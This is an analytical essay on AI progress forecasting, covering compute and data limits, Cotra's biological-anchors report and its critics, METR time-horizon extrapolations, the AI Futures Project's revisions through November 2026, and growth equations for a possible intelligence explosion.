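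The supply of text is a softer limit than the others. Reinforcement learning uses a growing share of compute and depends more on problems with checkable answers than on text. Models can also write training material themselves. Patel and Han's result suggests that choosing better text has helped more than improving the models, at least at small scale. But the amount of general web text used in training can't keep doubling every year or so, and it is unclear how well the substitutes will work at much larger scale.

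### Is scaling to 2030 on track?

In 2024 Epoch studied all these constraints and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power and chip supply to be the tightest limits, and considered single sites drawing 1 to 5 gigawatts plausible by then.

The forecast has held up well so far. New Carlisle passed 1 gigawatt years before 2030, and training compute needs to grow only 3.3-fold a year from Grok 4 in mid-2025 to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2030. A six-month run of that size would need about 32 million H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed, almost nine times Hyperion's planned capacity in January 2028. If the largest site's capacity keeps doubling every eleven months, one site could have that much by late 2030, and developers could reach that capacity sooner by linking several sites.

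Funding is the main doubt. A training run of that size would use tens of millions of H100 equivalents for half a year, so it depends on the investment boom continuing for most of the decade.

### When would factories reach Kurzweil's 10³⁵?

Kurzweil's original singularity required the world to add 10³⁵ operations per second of computing in one year. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports an earlier Epoch estimate that total capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year. If the total reached 15 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, about 10 million of them were added that year. If yearly additions grow 2.5-fold, the world will add about 26 million in 2026. An H100 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, so the 2026 additions would provide about 5 × 10²² operations per second.

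Production would have to grow by another factor of 2 × 10¹² to reach 10³⁵, which would take 31 years at 2.5-fold a year. It would reach that level in about 2057, only 12 years after Kurzweil's date.

The world could not afford to produce chips capable of 10³⁵ operations per second in 2057. With price-performance rising 49 percent a year, a dollar would buy about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second by then, so the chips would cost 2 × 10¹⁸ dollars in today's money, more than 16,000 times the world's present yearly output. If spending on chips stops growing at a tenth of present world output and price-performance keeps rising at the same rate, production would reach 10³⁵ operations per second in about 2087.

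Rising budgets can therefore speed up AI for some years, but they can't sustain the trend until mid-century. Once spending grows only as fast as the economy, computing power sold will grow about 1.5-fold a year unless chips start improving faster.

### What would a slowdown delay?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a slowdown in compute growth would affect METR's time horizon, which is the time a person needs to do software tasks that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

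In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, AC, where C is training compute and A is the gain from algorithms. Improving A takes experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)E^λ.

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. For that rate to stay constant, A must grow in proportion to E^(λ/β), so steady algorithmic progress requires steadily growing compute. A slowdown in compute growth therefore slows AI progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. If the time horizon is also a power law in effective compute, halving the growth rate of all research compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

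In tests on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the power law fitted fairly well over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off among the largest models. The models within each family differ in size but use the same methods.

One forecast is based on OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. This slowdown would delay the point at which AI agents can complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability from 2029 to 2033. For 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

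Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had found the same sensitivity in METR's original data. If the time horizon took twice as long to double, AI would become able to complete month-long tasks 4.8 years later, but if the measured horizon were half as long, the delay would be only 0.6 years. The researchers expected limits on compute to slow progress somewhat and extra investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss.

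The main disagreement is over whether algorithmic progress would slow if compute growth did. Suppose growth in training compute slows from fivefold a year to 1.5-fold. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, effective compute still grows 4.5-fold a year, which is 56 percent of the old rate on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as in Whitfill's model, effective compute grows at a quarter of the old rate.

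Developers might also get more out of the base models they already have. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared downloadable reasoning models with similar pretraining loss and found that their capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best downloadable reasoning models (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). But later training stages and longer reasoning also use compute, so these gains would continue at that pace only if a slowdown in compute growth affected pretraining alone.

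Whitfill's model leaves out the possibility that AI systems could do enough of the research to make up for scarce computing power. If they can, a slowdown in chip purchases would cause a much shorter delay than the model predicts.

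## How have forecasters since 2020 turned compute trends into dates?

Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*, written for Open Philanthropy and posted in September 2020, became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. It kept the outline of Moravec's calculation but started from the computing needed to train a mind, not to run one. Cotra then estimated when an AI developer could afford a training run of that size. She was forecasting a "transformative" model, meaning one whose many running copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

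### Biological anchors

Nobody knew how much computing such a model would need. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and estimated how much computing had gone into "training" it. The estimate depends on what counts as training, so she made six, which she called biological anchors. The table gives the medians that Epoch AI lists, in operations, assuming 2020 algorithms.

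| Anchor | What sets the amount | Median operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks of seconds to minutes | 10³² |
| Genome | A brain-speed network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same as short horizon, with tasks of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
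| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with tasks of days to decades | 10³⁷ |
| Evolution | All the nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that does 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 10²⁴ by adulthood. Cotra set the lifetime anchor far higher because engineers' first designs are usually much less efficient than nature's. A figure near 10²⁴ would also have implied that existing projects were already close to a transformative model, which they clearly weren't. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm.

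The neural-network anchors are the core of the report. They multiply three quantities:

C = F × H × N.

F is the number of operations the model does per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in a second (three or four words, for a language model). Cotra set F to roughly the brain's operations per second. N is the number of examples a network of a given size needs, according to scaling laws. H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much data it takes to find out whether a change has made the model better or worse. For a model that predicts the next word, H is about one subjective second. If the model has to learn from projects that take a year to succeed or fail, H is over ten million seconds. Cotra considered H her largest source of uncertainty and let it range from one second to a billion.

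She gave the medium-horizon anchor a weight of 30 percent, the other two neural-network anchors a combined 35 percent, the evolution and genome anchors 10 percent each, and the human-lifetime anchor 5 percent. She reserved the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

To estimate when developers could afford these amounts, she extended three trends. The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. From 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1 percent of the output of the world's largest economy. Better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years. Together, these trends make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year after 2025, or tenfold about every 2.5 years.

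Each year then has a largest affordable training run. The probability that a transformative model is affordable by that year is the share of the weighted distribution that lies below that run's compute. This came to about 8 percent before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The probability rises slowly after 2050 because by then prices and budgets are approaching their limits.

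In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030 and 35 percent by 2036. She had previously pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. Her main reason for the change was that she now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, since the automated researchers could develop the rest. Such a model might also need only short horizons, because programming gives quick feedback. She had also underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At her own growth rates, correcting that error moves the date less than three years earlier.

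### What the report got wrong

By 2026 the forecast looked about twenty years too late, although much of the reasoning behind it had held up. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, traces most of the error to the estimate of algorithmic progress. It draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's data. They had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year in this period, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and chip prices, but they expected algorithms to improve by 30 percent a year, and the actual gain was about 200 percent.

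The largest training run of 2020, for GPT-3, took about 10²³ operations. The table shows when effective compute would reach each anchor's median if it grew from that level at a constant rate.

| Anchor | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
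| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's own dates were later than those in the middle column because she expected growth to slow after 2025. For the medium horizon, correcting only the figure for algorithms gives 2032, so that figure accounts for most of the difference. The table is also evidence against the lifetime anchor, because developers have probably passed its median and no change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed so far.

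Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time for a transformative model because researchers would be working towards it less directly than they had on that benchmark. In fact progress was faster, probably because image recognition at the 2012 level was an easy problem on which researchers had already found most of the improvements. Even without her adjustment, a 16-month halving time gives 2037 for the medium horizon, so relying on that benchmark was the larger mistake.

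A commenter on Astral Codex Ten offers a different reading, pointing out that Cotra listed about five changes when she shortened her timeline in 2022, and none of them simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. A model with this many adjustable parts can produce an earlier date in many ways, so fitting the outcome later by correcting one number is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. Before the outcome was known, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research had argued that Cotra's final range was too narrow because she used single values for price and efficiency trends instead of distributions. Her 2020 model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates that many forecasters now treat as central.

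### Can a brain tell us anything about a date?

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, rejected the whole approach, arguing that brains and machines use computing so differently that the amount one uses is no guide to what the other needs. As a parody, he pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. He also expected a new method to replace the one whose computing requirements Cotra was projecting. The computing required depends on what researchers know, he argued, and if the existing method would take until 2050 to work, they would probably find another one first.

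Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report did not make. Cotra had estimated when it would become affordable to build transformative AI by training one enormous model with 2020 methods. She had not claimed that developers would build it that way, or given a full view of when it would arrive. On this reading the forecast is a soft upper limit on the date, since a better method could only bring AI sooner. Cotra herself thought the model gave too much probability to early dates, because of obstacles such as regulation, and too little to AI arriving by later dates, because researchers would have found other routes by then. Others disputed the premise that brains and machines have little in common. Deep learning borrowed some of its main ideas from neuroscience, and they thought the brain was a more efficient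 computer than Yudkowsky allowed.

The parody is a good argument against treating an anchor as a precise requirement. But watts are a poor stand-in for training compute, because adding power to a computer doesn't make its programs more capable, while adding training compute has improved models in a fairly regular way for years. Forecasters use the brain to make a rough guess at how far that process has to go. The choice of anchors also mattered less than either side supposed. Astral Codex Ten reports that dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the extreme anchors cancel out.

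Yudkowsky expected earlier dates because he thought a new method would replace deep learning. None had by early 2026, though the earlier dates now look right. The blogger nostalgebraist came closer to identifying the report's actual fault. He called it an elaborate wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law would continue, and added in passing that the figures for algorithms had very little support.

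According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, the main criticism from David Roodman, an economist who reviewed a draft in April 2020, was of its "ecumenical" approach. Cotra averaged the answers of several incompatible theories, which makes it hard to know how the forecast should change when one of them fails.

### From a date to a path

Cotra's three trends continue at the same pace regardless of what AI can do. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built a model in which AI speeds them up. He set one training requirement for AI that could do all cognitive work and a lower one for AI that could do a fifth of it. As effective compute rises from the lower level to the higher, AI takes over a growing share of tasks, including research on chips and algorithms. This automation and the investment that useful AI attracts raise effective compute further, so the next year's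 models automate more.

The result is the share of work automated in each year, instead of a single date. The length of the transition depends mainly on the gap between the two requirements, which is as hard to estimate as Cotra's anchors. Adding the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and Crox's corrected inputs moved it to 2030. Feedback from automation had barely begun by early 2026, so it can't explain why AI was already ahead of the 2020 forecast.

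In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that the central estimates of models of this kind now fall in the 2030s. They also warn that influential models have had little independent testing, and that forecasters have too few resolved forecasts to learn how accurate they are.

### Measuring ability by the length of a task

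All these models depend on a guess about how much computing is enough. Since 2025 many forecasters have avoided that guess by extrapolating trends in what AI systems can do. The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate.

METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, or estimates how long they would need, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each agent's results:

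p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half. The horizon is shorter if a higher success rate is required. If β is 1, for example, the horizon for 80 percent success is a quarter of the horizon for 50 percent.

The original doubling time of seven months, or about 210 days, shortened as METR tested newer models. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In the version of the post on Redwood Research's blog, he calculated by straight extrapolation that, with a doubling every 170 days, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability in four years, in August 2029. This would take 8.6 doublings, from about 26 minutes of work to a working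 month of 167 hours. A doubling time of 135 days would move the date to late 2028, and one of 210 days would move it to mid-2030.

He was not very confident in forecasting four years ahead, because growth in computing would probably slow towards the end of the period, which would make the date later, and AI might by then be speeding up its own development, which would make it earlier.

Such a forecast can go out of date within months, as one did in early 2026. In January the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40. In February METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In early March Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the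 year, if anyone could still measure it.

Measurement had become the larger problem. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings. METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person over eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. For many of the long tasks, METR had estimated the human time instead of measuring it. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

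### Where a straight extrapolation is weak

The horizon depends heavily on which tasks go into the test. Cotra noted that agents had written a C compiler and converted a large game to another programming language, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Both had precise specifications and results that a computer could check. On work like that she put the horizon above 100 hours, at least eight times the figure for METR's tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* draws the same distinction for software engineering. A company's everyday work is less well specified than METR's tasks or Cotra's examples, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do half of the company's 12-hour jobs.

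It is also unclear which horizon would count as human-level AI. Choosing a working year instead of a working month adds 3.6 doublings, or 20 months at 170 days each. Cotra doubts that the scale means much at that length. A hundred-question arithmetic test may take a child most of an hour, but it is a hundred 30-second tasks. A year-long software project may also be a collection of jobs that last a few weeks. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size by dividing them up. She thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing a six-month project into clean pieces may take two months. The horizon needed to automate long projects could therefore be anywhere from a few weeks to several years.

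Changes in the trend also make forecasting harder. The fall in doubling time from 210 to 135 days could be a lasting change that began with reasoning models, or partly noise from a few strong releases. After five years, the faster rate would give a horizon 28 times as long as the slower rate would.

The Epoch Capabilities Index depends less on any single set of tasks. It combines many benchmarks by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model that best fit the scores. Researchers can then compare models that never took the same tests, and add harder tests as the old ones become too easy. Epoch AI finds that the record score has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year.

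But no score on the index marks human-level AI. Forecasters have to relate the index to something people care about, and that relationship may not hold. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, finds that the leading AI developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points the index has risen. At that rate, four more years of 14 points a year would add 56 points and multiply revenue by more than 5,000. A company with $25 billion in annual revenue today would then take in more than the world's current annual output, so either the index will rise more slowly or each point will bring less revenue growth.

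### The AI Futures models

Kokotajlo's group became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. One of the timeline models behind it extrapolated METR's time horizon and gave a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

A physicist who blogs as titotal made the best-known criticism of this curve, which is that it is hyperbolic, so it reaches infinity at a finite date regardless of the data, and that many other curves fit the same few points. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the curve reaches infinity after 50 months (5/0.1). A target ten doublings away takes about 33 months to reach, and one 20 doublings away takes 44. AI that started out a thousand times less capable would therefore reach the same target only 11 months later,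 compared with 50 months later if every doubling took five months. The early date came largely from the assumed shape of the curve and hardly at all from how capable AI was at the time.

The group replaced the model in December 2025, but the new one was still sensitive to the same choice. Changing the parameter that makes doublings easier or harder could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder, the model's main milestone, from 2028 to 2049. A leading AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

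In August 2026 the group conceded that the time horizon had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for dates, since it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. The group instead gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The simplest version of the model assumes that u − 1 grows exponentially, where u is the uplift. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a u of 20. On these estimates, u − 1 would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

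This is a clearer target than a time horizon, but the starting value is very uncertain. A METR study found speedups of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average speedup of 4 in April 2026, which is probably too high. If Kokotajlo's other numbers stay the same, a starting value of 4 gives an automated coder in autumn 2027, and 1.04 gives one in spring 2030.

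The group was somewhat reassured that time horizons, uplift and revenue led to similar dates. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, which weakens the agreement as evidence, and they acknowledged that they might have unintentionally favoured their existing views. They made a separate estimate by comparing the scenario with events. By their measures, the world was moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as *AI 2027*, and a pace of 75 percent would put the automated coder in mid-2027.

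### The revision of November 2026

Less than three months later they changed their forecasts again. On 5 November METR published an assessment of Anthropic, which had given METR access to internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase.

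In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define it as AI good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

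They used several methods, most of which gave dates in 2027. Extending recent progress in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Anthropic's data on the share of its research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027, while employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up give mid-2028. The full model gives a median of February 2027 if the group keeps only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

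The February date is the least reliable of these, because keeping only the futures that match a surprising observation leaves the most extreme settings of a model that has just failed a test. When the group also required a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. The simpler extrapolations avoid this problem, but they cover short periods, and most depend on data or surveys from a single company. METR's range matters too, because a true acceleration of 1.3 would be much closer to what the group expected in August. Lifland and his colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

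## Can growth in computing become a true mathematical singularity?

Exponential growth never reaches infinity, because a quantity with a steady doubling time doubles only a finite number of times by any date. Extending a chart of computing prices therefore cannot produce a mathematical singularity. A singularity would require feedback, in which each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

### Machines that design machines

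The British statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known argument for such feedback in 1965. In a passage Ord quotes, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

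His argument shows that improvement could repeat, but not how much each machine would gain or how long each gain would take. If the first machine gained 10 points on some scale and each later one gained a tenth as much as the one before, the total gain would never pass 11.2 points.

In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff worked out a case in which the gains do not shrink. Genewein and colleagues credit him with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth through AI improving itself. Suppose each doubling of computing speed takes engineers two years of research, and machines then take over the research. Their first doubling also takes two years, but afterward they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that takes six months. As in the hyperbolic example at the start of this reference, these times add up to four years, at which point computing speed becomes infinite.

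The eleventh doubling in this series would take 17 hours and the twenty-first would take one minute, which is too little time to build a chip factory. Conventional chips would also reach their limit long before then, because their energy efficiency can improve only about 200-fold, or fewer than eight doublings.

Moravec later showed that the speed does not have to double with each generation. Suppose each generation of machines takes two years' worth of research to design, and generation n is n² times as fast as the first. The design times are then 2, 2/4, 2/9 and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years, so this series also reaches a mathematical singularity. If generation n is only n times as fast, the times are 2, 2/2, 2/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. Speed then rises exponentially, doubling about every 1.4 years, but stays finite. The exact boundary is only slightly above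 n. Ord gives it as n × log n × log log n and so on, and a singularity requires generation n to be faster than that.

This outcome would not necessarily be prevented even if research gets harder. Each doubling of transistor density has taken about 14 percent more research than the last. If that applied to Solomonoff's machines, each doubling would take 57 percent as long as the previous one instead of half as long, and the series would end after 4.7 years instead of four. But the 14 percent figure reflects research spending, which includes laboratory equipment, and faster thinking does not speed up equipment or factories.

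### The growth equation

Forecasters usually describe this kind of feedback with the equation

dA/dt = kAʳ.

A is the quantity that grows, such as the speed of computers or the efficiency of AI software. The constant k sets the initial pace, and r measures how strongly A feeds back into its own growth. Below r = 1, growth is slower than exponential. At r = 1 it is exponential. Above r = 1 it is hyperbolic, and A reaches infinity at time

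t* = 1 / [(r − 1)kA₀ʳ⁻¹].

The table starts each case at A = 1 and k = 0.5 a year, so all of them begin at the same pace.

| r | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 12 | 36 |
| 1 | 12 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 18 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 2 | infinite since year 2 | – | – |

After five years, the exponential has reached 12 and the curve with r = 1.1 has reached 18, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. After 20 years, the curve with r = 1.1 becomes infinite, while the exponential is still finite.

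Economists call r = 1 a knife-edge, because an exponent that could take any value is very unlikely to be exactly one. Ord points out that this argument assumes growth follows a power of A. Other equations produce growth faster than exponential but slower than hyperbolic, including the one behind Kurzweil's double exponential, in which knowledge W grows in proportion to W × log W.

One can test whether a growth equation makes A infinite in a finite time by adding up the time that each small gain takes. If A grows at a rate of A², later gains take so little time that the total is finite, and A becomes infinite within that time. If the rate is A × log A, the total has no limit, so A is finite at every date. Under this second equation, starting from A = e (about 2.7), A reaches 10¹⁰⁰ after 5.4 units of time and a number with a million digits after 14.7.

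In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil based his case for W × log W on the value of networks. Bob Metcalfe, who invented Ethernet, had proposed that a network of n users has a value proportional to n². Kurzweil thought this too high, because doubling the size of the internet makes it more useful to each person, but not twice as useful. He assumed that its value to each user is proportional to log n, so the value of the whole network is proportional to n × log n. Knowledge would become infinite at a finite date if it grew at a rate proportional to W², but would remain finite at Kurzweil's rate of W × log W.

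Ord finds the W × log W form plausible for a population of AI researchers who each benefit slightly from the others' work. But the form does not account for ideas getting harder to find. If that effect multiplies the speed of growth by even a small negative power of W, growth eventually becomes slower than exponential.

### How strong is the feedback in AI research?

The economist Charles Jones proposed a model of research in 1995 that lets forecasters estimate r from data:

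dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β).

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ measures the return to adding researchers. Jones expected λ to be at most one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers is fixed and β is positive, A grows more slowly than exponentially.

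Now suppose AI does all the research and A is the efficiency of AI software. A fixed amount of computing hardware, C, can then run C × A artificial researchers. Putting L = CA into the equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β).

When software becomes twice as efficient, the workforce doubles, which multiplies its output by 2^λ, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The exponent r is therefore 1 + λ − β, and growth leads to a mathematical singularity if λ is greater than β. Ord notes that this model describes an explosion of labour instead of intelligence, because the researchers increase in number but get no smarter. He regards it as something of a lower limit, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more capable.

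Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, averaged Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three branches of AI research and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is 1.39. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. The equation reaches infinity at month 19, although Chan and colleagues expect real limits to prevent that.

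By month 17 the software would be about 370 times as efficient as at the start. The result also depends on the starting pace. Doubling every 4.5 months is a 6.3-fold gain each year, about twice the threefold gain that studies of frontier training support. Starting from a threefold yearly gain, the tenfold speed-up takes about 29 months. But the calculation starts from today's pace, and full automation might raise that immediately. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate 10¹³ tokens a day. If a researcher's working day is equivalent to half a million tokens, that is the output of 20 million researchers, though they say the figure could be off by a factor of ten either way.

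The value of λ is suspicious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6. More researchers may help each other, but growth in computing power over the same years probably accounts for part of the effect. Because the same data determine both λ and β, lowering λ to one should also lower β. In a period of steady growth, L^λ has to keep pace with A^β, so the data mostly determine the ratio λ/β, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of researchers. With λ at one and the same ratio, β would be about 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. Keeping β at 1.01 would instead put r at 0.99, just below the threshold, but would not preserve that ratio.

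An explosion requires a ratio above one. The central estimates for the three branches range from 1.2 to 1.9, but their 90 percent intervals are much wider, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these intervals extend below one, so for those branches the data are also compatible with progress that fades after automation.

The estimates have biases in both directions. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by who published papers in a field, which leaves out helpful work in neighbouring fields. If rising compute made some of the software gains possible, the estimates are too high for a period when hardware stays fixed. They may be too low because they mostly ignore improvements made after pretraining, and because one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Economists have tested this kind of model only on technologies that improve by a few percent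 a year.

The most serious doubt is about experiments. Chan and colleagues report that if testing an idea takes a fixed share of the compute of a frontier training run, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause an explosion. More efficient algorithms don't remove this obstacle, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for training runs in the same proportion. Researchers may be able to learn enough from small experiments, as scaling laws already allow to some extent, but nobody knows how far this works. Overall, the evidence makes an explosion plausible after full automation, but the estimates of λ and β are too rough to support a date.

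### Progress comes in rounds

All these equations treat improvement as continuous. In practice, a new AI system has to exist before it can help to build the next one, and Ord shows that this changes the mathematics. Let Aₙ be the system's ability after n rounds of improvement, and let each round add an amount f(Aₙ):

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ).

If every round takes the same time, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so no choice of f can produce an infinity by that date. Even f(A) = A², which gives hyperbolic growth in the continuous equation, gives only double exponential growth when the rounds are equally long.

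Ord then lets the length of the rounds change. If round n takes time Tₙ, a mathematical singularity happens exactly when two conditions hold:

- The times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite number.
- Aₙ eventually passes every finite level.

A mathematical singularity requires both conditions. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … years, their sum has no limit, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many rounds fit into about 101 years. There is then a singularity even if round n adds only 1/n to A, because those gains add up without limit.

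Solomonoff's example meets both conditions because each round takes half as long as the last. If no round could take less than a month, there would be no mathematical singularity, but growth would still be extremely fast. The first five doublings would take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each later one would take a month. After four years, when speed would have become infinite without the minimum, the machines would be 64 times as fast as at the start. After five years they would be about 260,000 times as fast, and after ten about 3 × 10²³ times, if nothing else stopped them.

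Such a minimum seems very likely. A new way of printing chips takes decades to develop, and frontier training runs can take three months or more. AI agents can rewrite the software around a model within seconds, but Ord expects the gains from that to run out quickly if the model itself does not change. He therefore thinks that in an explosion, growth would probably speed up as AI took over research and the rounds got shorter, then settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off. Genewein and colleagues also expect an eventual S-curve, but say nobody knows when the slowdown would start.

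Li and colleagues reached a similar result with a different model, in which an improvement starts to help research only after a fixed delay. Any delay, however short, prevents A from becoming infinite. In the long run, the logarithm of A is multiplied by λ/β over each delay period. With a delay of three months and a λ/β of 1.39, the number of digits in A grows by 39 percent every three months, which is double exponential growth.

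A measurement can also become infinite without anything infinite happening. Suppose an AI system makes one mistake in every 100 hours of work, then one in every 1,000, and finally none at all. The average time between its mistakes has become infinite, but its chance of working for an hour without a mistake has only risen from 99 percent to 100 percent. Ord argues that METR's time horizon is somewhat like this, so it could become infinite when AI is perfectly reliable on one kind of task but still lacks other human abilities.

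### How well could anyone predict the date?

In the basic equation, r, k and the starting value determine the exact date of the mathematical singularity. Li and colleagues had improvements arrive at random instead, and more often as the software gets better. The condition for an explosion stays the same, but there is now a range of possible dates.

The relative uncertainty about the time left stays the same as the event approaches. If each improvement doubles the quality of the software and λ − β is 0.39, the standard deviation of the remaining time is about 37 percent of its expected value. That is about seven months when 20 months are expected to remain, and about three weeks when two months are. Smaller improvements make the date more predictable, because good and bad luck average out. If each one adds 10 percent, the standard deviation is about 14 percent of the expected time.

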